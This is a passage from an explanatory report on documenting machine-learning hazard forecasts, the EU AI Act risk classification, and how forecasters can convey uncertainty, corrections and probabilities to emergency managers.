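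The record must also show who may intervene. Gaube and colleagues provide a template for recording who monitors the system, how often, what authority they have and how they document their reasons. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in showed that two people shared formal responsibility for oversight, so each might leave a problem to the other. A duty forecaster and a shift supervisor could easily do the same. The trials did not measure whether the template improved oversight.

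### What the rules require

Few of these documents are compulsory for a hazard forecast. The technical regulations of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) distinguish recommended practices from standard practices, which member countries must follow unless they notify WMO that they cannot. The standard practices for observations include quality control and a description of each station in a common format. WMO does not appear to have a comparable binding rule for AI models.

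The International Telecommunication Union, WMO and the UN Environment Programme set up a focus group on AI for natural disaster management in 2020. It has since finished its work, and a wider UN initiative on AI and resilience to natural hazards has taken over. Their guidance is voluntary.

US federal agencies, including the National Weather Service, have firmer obligations under memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. AI is "high-impact" under the memorandum if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as safety. The agency must then test the system before use, write an impact assessment, monitor performance, train operators and provide for human oversight. Agencies had a year to comply. It is unclear whether a forecast that a meteorologist weighs against radar and other models is a "principal basis" for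 a warning. The memorandum does not bind state or county emergency managers.

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed requirements, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Developers of these systems must write technical documentation, including datasheets for the training data where relevant (Article 11 and Annex IV). The systems must log events automatically (Article 12). The people who oversee them must be able to understand their limits, guard against automation bias, override their output and stop them (Article 14).

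These duties were originally due to start in August 2026. ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amending law had entered into force.

Companies and agencies must keep the logs for at least six months, and longer if the system's purpose requires it. Six months would be too short for hail forecasts, because the agency could delete one summer's log before the next summer begins.

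### Is a hazard forecast high-risk under the EU AI Act?

Hazard forecasting is not on the closed list of high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, but two listed uses come close. Point 5(d) covers AI that dispatches emergency first responders or sets their priorities. Point 2 covers safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply these points to several forecasting tools, and the Commission's online page *Critical Infrastructure* repeats some of the examples:

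| System | Category in the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| General forecast or monitoring of floods, wildfires, weather or earthquakes | Not high-risk | It does not decide when or where to send responders |
| Wildfire forecast that triggers dispatch or clearly recommends where staff should go | High-risk | It does |
| Advance analysis of fire or flood risk that helps commanders place crews | Exempt | It only prepares a decision that people make later |
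| Live water levels linked to lock management for road traffic | High-risk | It directly protects the road system |
| Warning of a likely power cut, sent to a grid control room | Not high-risk | It is one precaution among several |

The European Commission published the draft for consultation on 19 May 2026. It is not binding, and the final version may differ.

On this reading, nearly all the models discussed so far would fall outside the high-risk category, because they give forecasters guidance or warn the public. Other cases are harder to classify. The second and third rows of the table both describe software that helps people place firefighters before a fire spreads, but the exempt system provides information for a later assessment, while the high-risk one gives a clear recommendation. A daily map that ranks ten valleys by fire risk provides information but also serves partly as a recommendation.

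The Commission says that human involvement, such as adding a reviewer, cannot change whether a use is on the list. Human involvement can only help a developer show that the software performs a narrow or preparatory task.

Automatic public alerts are also hard to classify. A machine-learning version of ShakeAlert would warn residents, not send out crews, so it seems to fall outside point 5(d), even though nobody would check its alerts first. But the draft suggests that "first response services" may include organisations that carry out evacuations and operation centres that handle disaster forecasting. Software that determines when those organisations act might therefore be high-risk. If the same alert stopped trains, EU product rules for rail systems could separately make the software high-risk.

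Point 2 has gaps too. It applies only if a member state has formally identified the operator as critical. A storm-surge barrier that protects homes is not clearly part of any infrastructure on the list. The electricity examples are also hard to reconcile, because software that finds anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about shutdowns, but not if it finds them for an operator to check.

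A forecast's risk category can also change when someone connects it to other software. The Commission treats linked AI systems as one system if together they materially influence a decision. A flood forecast that is not high-risk on its own could become part of a high-risk system when a company sells it with software that assigns rescue boats.

An emergency manager can get the documents without resolving these questions, because a purchase contract can require a datasheet, a model card and access to the logs whatever the legal category.

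### A one-page record for an imaginary hail model

The following record is invented, including its figures. It covers a model for a mostly rural region.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 2.1, in use since 1 April 2026. Contact: severe-weather desk |
| Intended use | Guidance for forecasters. At 2 p.m. each day from April to September, the model computes the chance of hail at least 1 inch across within 25 miles of a point before midnight. Not for automatic public warnings or hail size |
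| Data and known biases | Hail reports, radar images and weather-model forecasts, 2012 to 2023. Sensors in three rural counties detected hail on 40 days, but people reported it on only 14 of them. Rural probabilities are therefore too low |
| Training and test data | Training: 2012 to 2020. Choice of settings: 2021. Test: 2022 and 2023. No storm is in more than one set. The developer ran the final test once |
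| Baselines | Brier score against hail reports: 0.038 for the long-term average, 0.034 for a formula with two weather variables, 0.032 for this model |
| Calibration | Near 10%: 1,200 forecasts on 150 days, with hail reported after 9%. Near 30%: 300 forecasts on 60 days, with hail reported after 28%. Near 60%: 20 forecasts on 6 days, too few to judge |
| Outside its experience | Winter, land above 6,000 feet, and any input beyond the range in the training data. The software marks these forecasts |
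| Sensor failure | If radar data are more than 10 minutes old, the software treats them as missing, not as clear sky, and labels the forecast. Test score without radar: 0.035 |
| Override | The forecaster on duty may change or withhold any forecast without approval, and must enter a reason |
| Withdrawal | Immediately, if the duty forecaster finds corrupt inputs. After review, if the model fails to beat the two-variable formula over two seasons, or if hail follows fewer than 20 or more than 40 of 100 forecasts near 30%, counting one forecast a day |

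An emergency manager in one of the three rural counties can use the entry on biases to correct a forecast. People there reported hail on 35% of the days when sensors detected it, so a 10% forecast may mean a true chance of almost 30%. With only 40 days of sensor data, the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 50%, but 10% is clearly too low.

The baselines show that the simple formula provides two-thirds of the improvement over the long-term average. The developer should have stated outright that without radar, the model scores 0.035, which is worse than the formula's 0.034. Forecasters should therefore switch to the formula when the radar fails.

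The calibration entry gives the number of days as well as the number of forecasts, because forecasts for neighbouring places on the same afternoon are not independent, as with the tornado forecasts in Pittsburgh.

A well-calibrated model would fail the calibration rule for withdrawal by chance about 2% of the time. If events forecast at 30% began to occur only 15% of the time, the rule would detect the change about nine times in ten. However, the region has only about 30 suitable days a year, so collecting 100 takes more than three years. The agency therefore needs the immediate rule for faults that must be dealt with sooner.

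Under the Commission's draft, this model would not be high-risk. If the agency extended it to recommend where to send emergency crews before a storm, someone would have to review the classification.

### Do people complete and use these documents?

Most of the evidence comes from general-purpose repositories such as Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. No comparable survey of hazard models appears to exist.

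*What's documented in AI?* (2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. About 74% had something in the training section, but only 17% had anything on limitations and 15% on evaluation. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined about 98,000 models on the same site and found technical limitations documented for 17% of them. The two studies used different methods, but their results show no sign of improvement.

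A section of the record may be filled in and still contain very little. In a sample of 100 model cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that over 90% described the model's architecture and evaluation measures, and roughly 60% mentioned uses outside its scope. Many cards mentioned limitations, but few discussed them in any depth.

Records of data are no better. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, checked the documentation of 100 popular datasets on four sites:

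| Information | Share of datasets |
|---|---|
| Tasks for which people have already used the data | 95% |
| How people sampled, cleaned or labelled the data | 39% |
| When people collected the data | 19% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |
| Corrections of known errors | 0% |
| What happens to older versions | 0% |

Records most often lack the entries needed to trace a fault in the data archive. For example, a reviewer who suspects that hail labels changed in 2010 needs the collection dates and older versions of the data.

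The design of the form seems to have a large effect on what people record. Rondina and colleagues found summary statistics for every dataset on the two sites that had a place for them, and for none on the other two. Kapoor and colleagues report a similar effect at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About half the papers submitted in 2018 came with code and data. In 2019, after the organisers introduced a checklist, over 75% did, although sharing remained optional. Researchers were already discussing the problem, which may also have contributed to the rise.

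There is less evidence on whether anyone reads the documents. The forecasters interviewed by Cains and colleagues wanted to know a model's inputs, test results and weaknesses, but the researchers gave them that information, so the interviews don't show whether they would have looked it up themselves. No study appears to have measured how often forecasters open a model card during a storm.

Emergency managers ask for much the same information when they choose a product. For *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management*, Greenberg and Anderson (2026) consulted 49 people from 37 US organisations, who named performance more often than any other criterion. The suggested questions include whether a product has worked in the real world or only in simulations, whether the vendor is open about its shortcomings, and whether the agency could carry on if the technology failed.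 More than half of local emergency management agencies have at most one full-time employee, so a single page is much more likely to be read than a hundred-page file.

### When documents become paperwork

One objection is that developers will fill in forms just to satisfy a buyer or regulator, and nobody will learn anything from them. The low completion rates support this objection. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* cites research showing that such documents are often inconsistent and incomplete, and lack a clear purpose or organisational incentives.

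Software can save version numbers, rejected readings and forecasts more reliably than a person can, but it is much less useful for recording known biases. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) tested language models that write model cards from a developer's files. When the researchers withheld the paper describing the model, many more sections of the cards stayed empty. A language model can summarise what the developer wrote down, but it cannot discover a bias that the developer left out, such as unreported hail in a rural county.

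An entry can be removed if its opposite would not change what a forecaster or emergency manager does. "The developer is committed to accuracy" can be removed for this reason, but "The software treats missing radar data as clear sky" should stay, because a forecaster who knows this would distrust every low probability during a radar failure.

The most valuable entries let an outsider repeat a check without trusting the developer. To check calibration, an outsider needs only a complete list of forecasts with their issue times, including forecasts for quiet days, and a rule fixed in advance for deciding which reports count as hits. A company can publish this list without revealing how its model works. To check for leakage, the outsider also needs the list of storms in the training and test sets. To investigate a false alarm, the outsider needs the model version and the raw inputs as they arrived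 that day, because later corrections may have removed the fault.

The developer should deposit this material when the model goes into use, because promises to provide it later are often broken. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share their data on request, and 93% of them did not. Even deposited files may not be enough to reproduce a result. The editors of one journal issue spent 13 months trying to reproduce the results of 12 papers and succeeded with seven.

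*Abnormal low-magnitude seismicity preceding large-magnitude earthquakes* (Girona and Drymoni, 2024), the study discussed in "Neural networks that forecast earthquakes", is a good example of how to share a model's records. Its training and test data, scripts, trained models and results were published with a version number and a checksum. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it almost certainly changes if the file does. An outsider could use the published files to rerun the models and, with enough catalogue data from quiet periods, count the false alarms. Testing whether changes in the seismic network caused the apparent warning signs would also require the original ground recordings, which the description of the published files does not list.

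## Telling emergency managers how sure a forecast is

A good written record lets an expert examine a forecast in detail, but an emergency manager usually gets only a short message and has little time to act on it. In 2026, a reasonable forecast led to a disputed decision at this last step, and a wrong one was mistaken for expert advice.

On 6 June, the country singer Morgan Wallen cancelled an evening concert at Pittsburgh's Acrisure Stadium because of the weather forecast. WPXI published *Morgan Wallen cancels second Pittsburgh show* (2026) before 2 p.m. According to CBS News' *Morgan Wallen cancels second Pittsburgh show amid threat of inclement weather*, storms were forecast to cross the city between 4 and 6 p.m., with wind and hail the main threats and an isolated tornado possible.

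Six tornadoes did strike that day, but all were south of the city, hours before the concert was due to start. One touched down at about 2:50 p.m., according to Mansfield's *6 tornadoes confirmed in weekend storms*. At 3:04 p.m. the National Weather Service's *Severe Weather Statement* (2026) placed the northern end of a line of severe thunderstorms about 25 miles south-east of Pittsburgh. CBS News' *Photos show trail of destruction after 6 tornadoes hit Pittsburgh area* (2026) reports that the region also had winds of 60 to 80 mph and that one power company had 72,000 customers without electricity.

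When Morgan Wallen cancelled his Pittsburgh concert, thousands of fans were already downtown, and many complained online that the sky over the stadium looked clear. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Morgan Wallen Cancel His Saturday Concert at Pittsburgh Acrisure Stadium?* reports that Wallen replied that local officials had warned of strong winds, which could have made his large stage deadly. No AI forecast is known to have influenced the decision. An AI model had predicted storms near Pittsburgh a week earlier, according to Morrison, but it was not precise enough to show whether the stadium would be safe.

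Whether Wallen was right to cancel depends on the chance of dangerous wind at the stadium while people were near the stage, so the clear sky does not prove that he was wrong. None of the public statements gave that chance. Wallen's statement mentioned severe weather "throughout the rest of the day and night", a much longer period than the two hours in the forecast.

The other decision came during Hurricane Isaias, which struck the Gulf Coast as a Category 3 storm. An Alabama emergency manager wanted people to focus on the risk in his county, so he asked a chatbot to make a graphic, which showed where a "sting jet" might hit the coast. A sting jet is a narrow stream of very strong wind that descends inside some storms, mostly outside the tropics. A meteorologist saw that the graphic was wrong and called Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama. Myers told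 Grist that the chatbot did what the emergency manager wanted, but the result was not meteorologically accurate.

### What a single number hides

A forecaster has to convey the chance of the event, how confident anyone can be in that estimate, and whether somebody has checked the data behind it. Take three invented forecasts, each of which gives a 30% chance that a creek will flood a road tonight:

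| Forecast | Past forecasts near 30% | Upstream gauge | What the 30% means |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300, followed by 90 floods | A camera confirms the reading | The true chance is probably 25% to 35% |
| B | 10, followed by 3 floods | A camera confirms the reading | The true chance could be anywhere from 7% to 65% |
| C | 300, followed by 90 floods | Nobody has confirmed the reading | The chance will change as soon as someone looks at the gauge |

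Suppose the gauge in forecast C is equally likely to be working or jammed. The chance of a flood is 58% if it is working and 2% if it is jammed. The average is 30%, but a phone call to somebody who can see the creek would raise or lower that figure a lot. The emergency manager should make that call before any expensive decision. The call would add little to forecast A.

A model that doesn't account for a possible gauge fault would compute 58%, not 30%. The forecaster then has to lower the figure to allow for the fault and explain why.

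Colours can hide even more information than a single number. Gulacsik et al. (2022) examined colour-coded email briefings from the NWS and said it was still unclear how the colours affect users' understanding. They defined risk as a combination of an event's severity and likelihood. On a scale that combines the two, a probable minor flood and an unlikely deadly one could both be orange, although emergency managers would need a road sign for the first and an evacuation plan for the second.

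A busy reader can take a label such as "low confidence in flooding" to mean that a flood is unlikely. A range ("probably between 10% and 50%") or a reason ("the gauge may be faulty") is harder to misread.

### How people read words and numbers

Words such as "likely" mean different things to different people. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. In 2014, David Budescu and colleagues reported that members of the public in 24 countries took these terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. When the researchers put the numerical range next to the word, people's estimates moved closer to the intended meaning.

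The public also seems to want numbers. In a study of hurricane forecasts described by Embry-Riddle, a US university, nearly 90% of those surveyed preferred forecasts that included some percentages to those that used only words and symbols.

There is less research on emergency managers. *Understanding emergency manager forecast use in severe weather events* (2018) noted a lack of studies on what kinds of uncertainty information they understand. In one of the few experiments, Wernstedt, Roberts and colleagues surveyed 231 US county emergency managers for *How emergency managers (mis?)interpret forecasts*.

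Each of them imagined a forecast, covering the next three months, of a destructive flood in a community of 1,000 homes. The survey software randomly chose one of four wordings. The emergency managers then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to activate a costly plan to protect the homes:

| Wording | Share who rated activation 5 or higher |
|---|---|
| "1 out of every 10 homes" could suffer severe damage | 68% |
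| "0.1 probability" that homes could | 39% |
| "9 out of every 10 homes" could | 69% |
| "0.9 probability" that homes could | 53% |

When the stated risk was 10%, the change of wording made a large difference. More emergency managers leaned towards action after reading "1 out of every 10" than after reading "0.9 probability", although the second risk is nine times as high. Each group had fewer than about 60 people, so the difference between these two groups could be due to chance.

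Wernstedt and colleagues treat "1 out of every 10 homes" and "0.1 probability" as equivalent because the expected damage is the same. But a reader could reasonably take the first to mean that about 100 homes will suffer damage, and the second to mean a 90% chance that none will. So part of the gap may come from this difference in meaning rather than from poor number skills. The forecaster should say whether the percentage is the chance that the flood happens or the share of homes that it damages.

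Wernstedt and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on whether people understand frequencies or probabilities better, and they do not claim that either format leads to better decisions. A forecaster can give both by writing "30% (3 in 10)".

The same survey found a larger effect when it described outcomes as gains or losses. The emergency managers chose between a plan with a certain result and a gamble with the same average result. When they read that the certain plan would "save exactly 25 homes" out of 100, 65% chose it. Only 9% chose it when they read that it would result in "the destruction of exactly 75 homes", which is the same outcome. A message that compares protective plans should therefore give both the number saved and the number lost.

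The questions were hypothetical, and only 17% of the 1,350 people invited took part. The floods in them were weeks or months away, so the results may not apply to decisions about a flood expected tonight.

### More information and earlier evacuations

Numbers help only if the reader can use them. In *Informational Determinants of Large-area Hurricane Evacuations* (Dormady, 2022), 81 emergency managers and other public safety officials, plus 227 students, decided whom to evacuate and when. The researchers based the scenario on Hurricane Rita, which struck near the Texas–Louisiana border in 2005, but did not tell participants which storm it was. Participants received new information in steps that matched the National Hurricane Center's advisories.

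Participants randomly assigned the most complete forecast data, which included alternative storm tracks, gave residents 16.6 to 22.8 more hours to leave, according to Ohio State University. Those with stronger number skills ordered evacuations about nine hours earlier than those with weaker skills, who also evacuated tens of thousands more people than necessary.

The finding on complete data is stronger than the one on number skills because the researchers randomly assigned the information participants received, whereas people with better number skills may have differed in other ways. Almost three-quarters of the participants were students. Because Rita struck land, an early evacuation order was bound to look like a good decision, but the same order would have moved people unnecessarily if the storm had turned away.

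Even so, people given more information about the forecast's uncertainty acted sooner in this experiment, which is evidence against the common belief that officials need a simple answer and will freeze if they see uncertainty.

### When a 4% chance justifies action

The cost-loss rule turns a probability into a decision. If protection costs C and would prevent a loss of L, act when

probability of the event > C ÷ L

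Suppose it costs $20,000 to move a town's vehicles and equipment out of a storm's path, and a direct hit would destroy $1 million worth of them. Moving them is worthwhile if the chance of a hit is above 2% (20,000 ÷ 1,000,000). At a 4% chance, the expected loss from leaving them in place is $40,000, twice the cost of moving them, so the town should move them.

The benefit appears only over many forecasts. Over 100 days with a 4% chance of a storm, the town would spend $2 million if it acted every time and lose about $4 million in four storms if it never acted. The move would prove unnecessary on the other 96 days, and the emergency manager needs to be ready to explain this to the council beforehand.

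The rule works only if the probability is right. If storms follow only 1% of the "4%" forecasts, the town spends $2 million to prevent $1 million in losses. An emergency manager should therefore ask how well calibrated the forecasts are. The Pittsburgh office could not judge Nadocast's calibration from two remembered successes.

It also assumes that protection works completely. If moving the vehicles saves only half their value, the threshold doubles to 4%, and at a 4% forecast, moving them and leaving them have the same expected cost.

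The simple rule leaves out the option of waiting, which is where confidence in the estimate matters most. Suppose the data behind the 4% are thin, and an update in three hours will change the figure to either 0.5% or 7.5%, with equal probability. The town can act now for $20,000 or wait and act only if the chance rises:

½ × $20,000 + ½ × (0.5% × $1,000,000) = $12,500

Waiting is cheaper on average if the town still has time to act after the update. If overtime and hired drivers raise the cost of a late move to $40,000, waiting costs $22,500 on average, and the town should start now. The town also gains nothing by waiting when no update is likely to change the probability. The time of the next update is therefore as useful to an emergency manager as the probability.

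Several other things are hard to put into the formula. Deaths and injuries have no agreed monetary value, and an evacuation can itself kill people. The agency that pays for protection may not be the one facing the loss. For example, a fire department spends its own overtime budget to save other people's homes. A small agency may also run out of money after three correct decisions to act, even though acting would save more than it costs in the long run. An unnecessary evacuation may also make residents slower to leave next time.

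An emergency manager can work out a rough probability threshold for each action before the season starts. Closing a low-lying road for a night might be worthwhile at a 5% chance of flooding, and evacuating a hospital only at 50%. During a storm, the manager then only has to compare the forecast with these thresholds.

### False alarms and trust

The evidence on whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings is mixed. Wernstedt and colleagues asked some of the emergency managers how they would react if they had taken costly action and no flood had come. Only 18% said they would be less willing to act on a similar forecast in future, 56% expected no change, and the rest said they would be more willing. When the question was about an emergency manager they did not know in another county, 48% expected that person to become less willing.

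The real effect probably lies between the two answers. People like to appear steadfast, so they may understate their own reaction, but they may also overestimate how strongly others would react. Both groups imagined only one false alarm, so their answers do not show how people would react to repeated ones.

Emergency managers also risk more personally by missing a flood than by raising a false alarm. In the same survey, 64% said they would worry about their jobs after failing to act before a flood, compared with 18% after acting when no flood came. Someone with these incentives will tend to raise too many alarms, and most of the burden will fall on residents.

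In 2009, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that US tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false alarm ratios. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. This suggests that repeated false alarms weaken the public's response to warnings, but the study did not measure how people responded, and areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways.

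It can be hard to tell why someone didn't act on a warning. In one account from 6 June, resident Nanette George told Mansfield that she received the tornado warning on her phone and kept cleaning her camper van until a gust rocked it. She may have remembered earlier false alarms, or she may have been busy.

Stating the uncertainty does not seem to destroy trust. Gulacsik et al. (2022) cite evidence from a 2015 experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn that adding explicit uncertainty information preserves trust better than reducing false alarms does. The volunteers, who were not emergency managers, used a temperature forecast and advice from a decision aid to decide repeatedly whether to salt a town's roads against ice. A small cut in false alarms did not clearly change how often they followed the advice, but showing them the chance of freezing did.

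A dry night proves a forecaster wrong if they said "the road will flood tonight", but a forecaster who said "there is a 30% chance" should expect a dry night seven times out of ten. A forecaster who gives probabilities can therefore lose trust only over a long run of forecasts.

### An overconfident message, rewritten

Forecast C, with its unconfirmed gauge, could easily reach an emergency manager in this form:

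> AI model predicts flooding at Mill Road bridge tonight. Close the road.

This invented message turns a probability into a certainty and leaves no room for the possibility that the gauge is jammed. A better version would be:

> **Flood forecast for Mill Road bridge, issued Tuesday at 4:10 p.m.** There is a 30% chance (3 in 10) that Mill Creek will cover the road at the bridge between 8 p.m. tonight and 4 a.m. tomorrow. On a normal October night, the chance is about 1 in 500. We checked the radar, which shows steady rain over the upper valley, and confirmed that all the other data arrived on time. The upstream gauge shows the creek rising fast, but nobody has confirmed this. If the reading is right, the chance of flooding is nearly 60%. If the gauge is faulty, the chance is about 2%. The duty hydrologist lowered a machine-learning model's estimate to 30% because the gauge reading is unconfirmed.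 A crew should reach the gauge by 5:30 p.m., and we will issue the next update at 5:45 p.m.

The longer message lets different people make different decisions. A road supervisor who can put up barriers in ten minutes can load them onto a truck and wait for the update. The manager of a campsite beside the creek needs four hours to move everyone, so she or he has to start now.

Comparing 30% with the risk on a normal night shows that it is unusually high, 150 times as great. But "150 times the normal risk" should never appear without the 30%, because the same phrase could describe a rise from one in a million to one in 6,700. In Pittsburgh, a tornado risk "hundreds of times" the average was only about 4%.

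The rewritten message also replaces the instruction to close the road with the facts the emergency manager needs to make that decision. The forecaster understands the creek but may not know, as the emergency manager does, that the road is the only route to the hospital.

A public alert about immediate danger needs a different form. When the San Juan River was flooding, a New Mexico county sent residents a message that told them to evacuate but did not name the sender or the places at risk. Grist reports that, at the request of the disaster researcher Jeannette Sutton, software from the company EM1 produced a revised version that told residents to leave for higher ground and warned them not to walk or drive through floodwater. The revision gave no probability, which was sensible because the river was already over its banks.

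The software left blanks for the flooded location, the evacuation area and the source of updates, which a person had to fill in. That is safer than inventing the missing details. The danger in Alabama was that the chatbot supplied a plausible meteorological detail that the emergency manager could not check. A chatbot can improve the wording of a forecast, but a forecaster should supply or approve every fact about the hazard.

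### Understatement

A message can also understate a real danger. A few weeks after the Thomas Fire of 2017, heavy rain sent mud down the burnt slopes in Montecito, California, killing 23 people. Santa Barbara County had told people in the voluntary evacuation zone to "stay alert to changing conditions and be prepared to leave immediately". Most should have left at once, but many took the notice as optional, and some did not want to evacuate for a second time in a month.

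People may have heard "voluntary" as an assessment of the danger, when it described the legal force of the order. A message can separate the two by saying, "We cannot force you to leave, but people who stay could die."

A single best estimate can also understate the danger. *Uncertainty in River Forecasts and Implications for Emergency Management* (Hoss, 2013) reports that the daily NWS flood forecasts of the time gave one expected water level for each of the next four days. These forecasts could be off by several feet and tended to be too low, more so at longer lead times.

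Suppose a forecast puts a river's crest at 18 feet and the levee is 20 feet high. If past forecasts at that lead time were 1 foot too low on average, and the remaining error is typically 2 feet, the chance that the river will top the levee is about 31%. A forecaster who knows these figures should give that probability next to the expected level, because many readers would conclude from the level alone that the town is safe.

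Emergency managers often allow for such errors themselves. *Increasing the Value of Uncertain Weather and River Forecasts for Emergency Managers* (Hoss and Fischbeck, 2016) reports interviews with 17 of them in river towns, who translated forecasts to the local terrain and treated forecast uncertainty as one of many uncertainties to manage. But a newcomer may not know that the forecasts tend to be too low. An experienced manager who adds 2 feet out of habit will also overcorrect if the agency fixes the bias without telling anyone.

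Caution can also lead forecasters to understate a risk. A forecaster who fears criticism for a false alarm may report a 4% chance of a tornado as "tornadoes are not expected". That is true in a sense, but an emergency manager who acts at 2% would then do nothing. People may also fail to act if a radar or gauge has failed and nobody tells them, because they may take the lack of a warning to mean that someone has looked and found nothing. A short notice such as "We cannot currently measure rain in the upper valley" would prevent this.

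### How to withdraw a forecast

A forecaster may need to withdraw a forecast because the data were faulty, or lower it because the weather has changed. An emergency manager needs to know which happened, because readings from a faulty gauge are not evidence of whether a creek will flood.

Suppose that the crew at Mill Creek finds a branch under the sensor. The correction could read:

> Tuesday, 5:20 p.m.: We withdraw the 4:10 p.m. flood forecast for Mill Road bridge. A branch had jammed the upstream gauge, and the crew reports that the creek is low. The chance of flooding tonight is about 2%, still higher than normal because of the rain. You can end measures taken only because of the earlier forecast. We will send the next update at 8 p.m. Until the gauge works again, we will use radar and a crew member at the creek.

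The new figure is 2%, not zero, because the rain is real. Simply cancelling the forecast could lead people to assume all danger had passed. In the correction, the agency also tells the emergency manager how it will watch the creek while the gauge is out of service.

If the crew instead finds that the gauge is working but the rain has stopped, the forecaster should call the new message an update: "The chance has fallen from 30% to 5% because the rain ended earlier than forecast." The earlier forecast was reasonable, and apologizing for it would teach people to expect certainty.

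The correction has to reach everyone who received the forecast, through the same channels. After the Nevada false alert, the explicit correction came late and on a different channel. Emergency managers pass forecasts on to schools, hospitals and road crews, so a correction should also ask them to forward it. A message number helps them match the correction with the forecast it replaces.

The forecaster should send the correction as soon as the fault is clear, even if nobody knows the cause. "The gauge reading is wrong, and we are investigating" is enough to stop an unnecessary evacuation. But a forecaster who only suspects a fault should not withdraw the forecast. If the gauge still has a 50% chance of being right, the correct message is the 30% forecast with its warning that the reading is unconfirmed.

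Some decisions cannot be undone. If the Pittsburgh forecast had improved at 3 p.m., the organisers could not have brought back a concert they had already called off. For such decisions, a forecaster can ask the organisers beforehand for their deadline and schedule an update just before it.

### What emergency managers want

The information that emergency managers need changes as a hazard approaches. In Jolley, Meister and colleagues, in *Identifying the Information Preferences of Emergency Managers During Fire Weather Events*, a student research project, 292 US emergency managers chose the most important type of information at five points before dangerous fire weather. The survey ran in February and March 2025. These were the most common choices:

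| Time before the event | Most important information | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | Chance | 36% |
| 3 days | Location | 36% |
| 1 day | Weather conditions | 32% |
| 4 hours | Weather conditions | 44% |
| 1 hour | Weather conditions | 53% |

An early message, sent when an emergency manager is deciding whether to add staff, should therefore give the probability first. A few hours before the event, details such as wind speed, wind direction and humidity matter more. One emergency manager, looking at a map of risk categories, asked how exact the margin between two categories was. The same manager wanted fire-prevention tips only to pass on to the public.

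Emergency managers already have too much information to read. Greenberg and Anderson consulted a group of them, who most often named keeping track of an unfolding situation as their hardest task. One from a rural area described constantly filtering "white noise" to find what partners need to know. Many hoped that AI could predict the effects of a disaster, summarise data and identify when a plan calls for action. That last use would fit well with cost-loss thresholds if the software receives both the forecast's probability and any warning about unchecked data.

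Many of them were also concerned about the accuracy of current models and about losing human knowledge and judgement. Some worried that less experienced staff would miss errors in a chatbot's output and act on them. *To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a Virginia Tech case study based on workshops with American emergency managers, found similar caution about bias and "black box" systems that do not show how they reach a result. Participants wanted AI to supplement human judgement when lives are at stake.

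Workshops attract people interested in the subject, so these views may not be typical. The views are also about AI in general, from grant-writing assistants to flood models. An emergency manager who distrusts a chatbot may still accept a hurricane model that has forecast well for two seasons.

### Does it matter if the message says "AI"?

The public seems to trust AI forecasts less than physics-based ones. In a Met Office survey of more than 6,000 UK adults, about 80% said they would be confident making decisions with forecasts from physics-based models, compared with about 40% for AI forecasts. About 78% rated physics-based forecasts as accurate, and about 45% rated AI forecasts as accurate, Meteorological Technology International reported in August 2026.

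The survey compared forecasts that people have used all their lives with ones that most had only imagined, so it does not show how people would react to the same forecast with and without an AI label. The interviews with NWS forecasters by Cains and colleagues came closer to testing this and found no meaningful difference, but forecasters can examine a model for themselves.

Emergency managers may react differently from either group. They lack a forecaster's training, but many know the local forecaster personally and can call to ask whether the forecast makes sense. A good experiment would send them identical flood forecasts, randomly labeled as coming from a physics-based model, an AI model, or an AI model with review by a named forecaster. It would record what they did and how much they said they trusted the forecast. No such experiment appears to have been done.

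Agencies should say when an AI model produced a forecast, even if this causes some distrust. An emergency manager who found out only after a false alarm would distrust the agency's other messages too. Naming the source also helps managers recognise when an app and the weather service are passing on the same AI forecast.
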